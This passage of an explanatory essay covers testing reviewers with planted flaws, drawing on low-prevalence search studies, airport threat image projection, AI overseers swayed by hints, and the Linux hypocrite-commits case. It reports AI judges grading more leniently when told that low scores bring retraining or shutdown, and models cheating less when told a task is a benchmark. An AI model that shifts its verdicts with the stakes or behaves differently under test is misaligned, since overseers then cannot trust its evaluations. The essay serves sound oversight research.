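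Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied specialists who read mammograms. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of known cases when they read the cases during clinical work, where cancer is rare. Specialists missed 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common.

People also seem to adjust to how often each type of target appears. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a test with a realistic number of flaws overall could give too high a catch rate for one type of flaw if that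 type is more common in the test than in real work.

It's uncertain how far these results apply to people who review AI work. Part of the effect may come from haste. As *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains, people who nearly always answer "absent" can fall into a habit of giving that answer too soon. In some experiments, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A programmer who spends 50 minutes on a review has plenty of time to reconsider, but he or she might still read less carefully after weeks without finding a serious bug.

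A language model that reviews each piece of work in a fresh conversation can't detect that flaws have become rare. Its instructions or training may still lead it to expect a certain number of flaws, especially if most of the work it was trained on was flawed.

### Planted targets and feedback

Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. The bursts also led to more false alarms.

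In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this remedy in four experiments. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, where they got no feedback. Scattering the extra displays worked about as well as grouping them in the middle.

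The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the next experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the extra targets were of one type, students got better at finding that type but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at objects that resembled the more frequently planted target, which may explain the difference.

The last experiment compared planting with and without feedback. Without feedback, students improved only on the type of target that made up 80% of the extra targets. With feedback, they also improved somewhat on the type that made up the other 20%. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting helps mainly because it makes targets seem more common, and that feedback adds to the benefit by showing people the targets they missed.

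The participants were students looking for letters, and they raised too few false alarms to show whether they had become more willing to report a target. Planting may also be no better than simpler precautions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test cases detected cancer no better than having two people screen each case.

### Threat image projection

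Airports have planted targets in real work for more than two decades. As a passenger's bag goes through the scanner, software called threat image projection sometimes adds a gun, knife or bomb from a library of X-ray images to the picture of the bag. If the screener reports the weapon, a message appears saying it was fictional. The software also alerts screeners when they miss one, and it records the results.

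Airports use the results to monitor and train individual screeners. According to Becker and colleagues, US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works because its performance data are classified.

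Scoring one screener fairly takes a lot of data. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling results and using a large library of images that represent the real threats. They also recommend accounting for the type of weapon, its angle, how much other objects cover it and how cluttered the bag is. Otherwise, a screener who gets harder images will look worse than an equally skilled colleague. About 100 inserted images per screener may be enough to measure performance reliably if the images are challenging. Even then, the 95% Wilson interval for a screener who catches 80 of them runs from 71% to 87%.

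Screeners can also learn to recognize the inserted images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that the weapon may seem to float or to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. It may also lie at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag or have a distorted shape. Screeners rated 24% of a representative sample of images as having such signs, and 26% as showing an unrealistic scenario. A screener who relied on the signs at work could score well without being good at finding real weapons, though the ratings don't measure how often this happens. If the library is small, screeners might also remember individual images.

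The US Federal Aviation Administration recognized early that screeners' performance on inserted images might not predict how well they find real weapons. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a plan to compare screeners' hits and false alarms on fictional and real threats. A laboratory can make this comparison because it can put real weapons in bags.

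### Testing people who review AI work

An organization could test its reviewers in a similar way, telling them that some of the work they receive has planted flaws but not which pieces. After each review, it would tell them whether they had missed a planted flaw and what it was. If the planting never stops, reviewers have no reason to try harder at particular times, so the measured catch rate reflects how they normally work.

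Choosing how often to plant flaws is harder. Suppose 1% of the work has a serious natural flaw, and the organization plants a flaw in another 1%. Reviewers then see flaws twice as often as before, and the organization needs 6,000 reviews to get results on 60 planted flaws. Planting flaws in 10% of the work would take only 600 reviews, but reviewers would see about 11 times as many flaws as they would without planting. That could make them more alert, which helps while the planting continues. If it stops, the measured catch rate may no longer apply.

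Feedback makes measurement harder too. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that people who keep getting feedback on shifted indexes may learn to catch those without getting better at catching faulty algorithms. Their detection rate would then rise faster for planted flaws than for natural ones. Similarly, training CriticGPT on planted bugs helped it most with bugs of the same kind. Researchers could check for this effect by leaving some types of flaw out of the routine planting and testing reviewers on them only occasionally.

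### Models that expect an error

A hint in a model overseer's instructions could affect it the way a change in how often flaws appear would. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. In one comparison, they told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code as either vulnerable or safe. They made each claim about every piece of code, so neither claim helped the models tell which pieces were vulnerable.

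The table shows how the "vulnerable" label changed the models' verdicts, compared with the "safe" label. All figures are in percentage points, and the last column is the change in paired discrimination.

| Overseer | Vulnerable code flagged | Harmless code flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +41 | +45 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 | −4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 | +5 |
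| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 | +2 |

Labeling the code as vulnerable made most of these models flag more code, but did little to help them tell vulnerable code from harmless code. GPT 5.2 instead flagged less. The researchers also varied the author's reputation and the wording of the task. Across all of these hints, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms.

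Some of the extra detections were also lucky guesses. When the researchers attributed the code to a senior security engineer, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable pieces that it had passed both when they named no author and when they named a junior developer. It identified the real vulnerability in two of the nine, was partly right in another two, and reported the wrong problem in the other five.

These models could barely tell the two kinds of code apart, whatever their instructions. About half of their flags were correct, as guessing would give on a set with equal numbers of both. An overseer with good reasons for its verdicts may be harder to sway. In line with this, hints about the author or an earlier verdict changed verdicts less for vulnerabilities that follow a recognizable pattern than for those that take more reasoning to find.

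Stronger models can be misled too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on solutions to physics problems. The researchers took 50 sound solutions, gave the models a wrong final answer for each, and told them it was known to be correct. The share of solutions the models flagged was 58 percentage points higher than when they were given the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although none of the steps was wrong.

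The opposite trick made the models miss real errors. The researchers gave them 82 solutions that reached a wrong answer and told them that this answer was known to be correct. The models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer.

If a researcher tells an overseer that a document contains an error, the result doesn't show how often the overseer would have objected unprompted. The result may still help measure how well the overseer can locate an error. To measure a detection rate, the researcher should give the overseer the same instructions it will have in real work.

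### Models that know what their verdicts will cause

A verdict also has different consequences in a test than in real work. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. In some trials, the researchers also told the judges that low scores would get the model that wrote the responses retrained or shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

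The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change was in a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe when told nothing about consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges flagged the same share of responses or a smaller one, but that count probably overstates how consistent the effect is because it includes comparisons with no change. Some judges also flagged fewer of the safe responses, so part of the change was a general reluctance to object.

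Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments and found no sign that it had considered the consequences. So the stakes may have affected an overseer's verdict even if its reasoning never mentions them.

In real work, an overseer may learn that its approval will release a product. If a test doesn't mention this, it may overstate how strict the overseer will be. It could instead understate the strictness of overseers that are more careful when the stakes are high.

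### Models that suspect a test

Models often notice when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute describes this and related problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's news report on the institute's work, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some trials, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts with that sentence and 34% without it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, cheating in 53% with it and 57% without it. peralice calls the results, which come from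 a single task, very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

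All of this evidence concerns models that were themselves being tested. It doesn't directly show that a model checking somebody else's work would also change its verdicts if it suspected a planted flaw. That inference seems reasonable, because the same models can do both jobs and planted flaws can leave signs of editing. But it is hard to predict how the verdicts would change. An overseer might look harder during a test, which would make the measured detection rate too high. If it thinks the test is about false alarms, it might hold back objections that it would raise in real work.

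Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving an overseer the same parents and altered versions twice, once in a benchmark format and once among its ordinary work, and comparing how often it flags each. If it flags more of both in the benchmark, it has probably become more suspicious in general. If it flags more altered versions but no more parents, it may be checking more carefully, or it may have learned what a planted flaw looks like. Harmless control edits would help separate those two explanations.

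### Planting flaws in live work

Putting planted flaws in ordinary work makes a test harder to recognize, but a planted bug that a reviewer misses could end up in a product and cause damage. Threat image projection avoids this risk because the weapon exists only in the picture, so nothing dangerous gets on the plane if a screener misses it.

The safest arrangement, similar to the one at airports, is for the organization to give the reviewer an altered copy and build the product from the original. If the reviewer corrects problems in the copy that weren't planted, somebody has to make the same corrections in the original.

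The organization needs a register of every planted flaw. Each entry should give the exact change, everywhere the altered version went, who is responsible for removing it, and the deadline. Before each release, a program can search for the recorded changes and block the release if it finds one. The overseer must not be able to read the register, and ensuring this takes some care when the overseer is a model that can search the organization's files.

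Restoring the original line may not remove every copy of a planted flaw. Suppose a researcher plants a shifted index in a moving-average function, and a programmer copies the function into another project before the test ends. Correcting the first project leaves the bug in the second. Setting a short deadline and keeping altered versions out of shared code both limit this risk. Altered versions should also stay out of model training data, unless training on them is the purpose.

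Reviewers and whoever is responsible for the work should agree to the tests beforehand, but they don't need to know when a test will happen. Airport screeners know that the system inserts test images, and they still miss many of them.

### The Linux patches

A University of Minnesota study shows what can happen when reviewers are tested without their consent. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested the volunteers and professionals who review changes to Linux, the open-source operating system. They used false names to email a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to make the code vulnerable. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" in a paper accepted for a security conference in 2021.

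The researchers planned to point out the flaw in any patch a maintainer approved, before anyone added it to the code, and to send a correct patch instead. They said they wanted to expose weaknesses in the review process, not to criticize individuals. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects. The researchers later apologized for not getting permission, but explained that maintainers who knew about the study would have watched for flawed patches.

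The maintainers saw the study as a breach of trust. In April 2021, a doctoral student in the same research group sent more faulty patches. The student said these came from a new tool for finding bugs, but the maintainers had no register of planted flaws to check, so they couldn't tell an honest mistake from a planted one. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on" and banned contributions from the university. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier patches and found most of them sound. The researchers withdrew their paper.

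Wu and Lu were right that a warning about particular patches would have spoiled the test. But they could have asked the project's leaders for permission. The leaders could then have announced that tests might happen sometime in the coming year, kept the register, and stopped any flawed patch that reviewers approved.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later examined the patches sent under false names. It reported that the maintainers had rejected or ignored every flawed patch. They had accepted one that was meant to be flawed, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood how the code worked.
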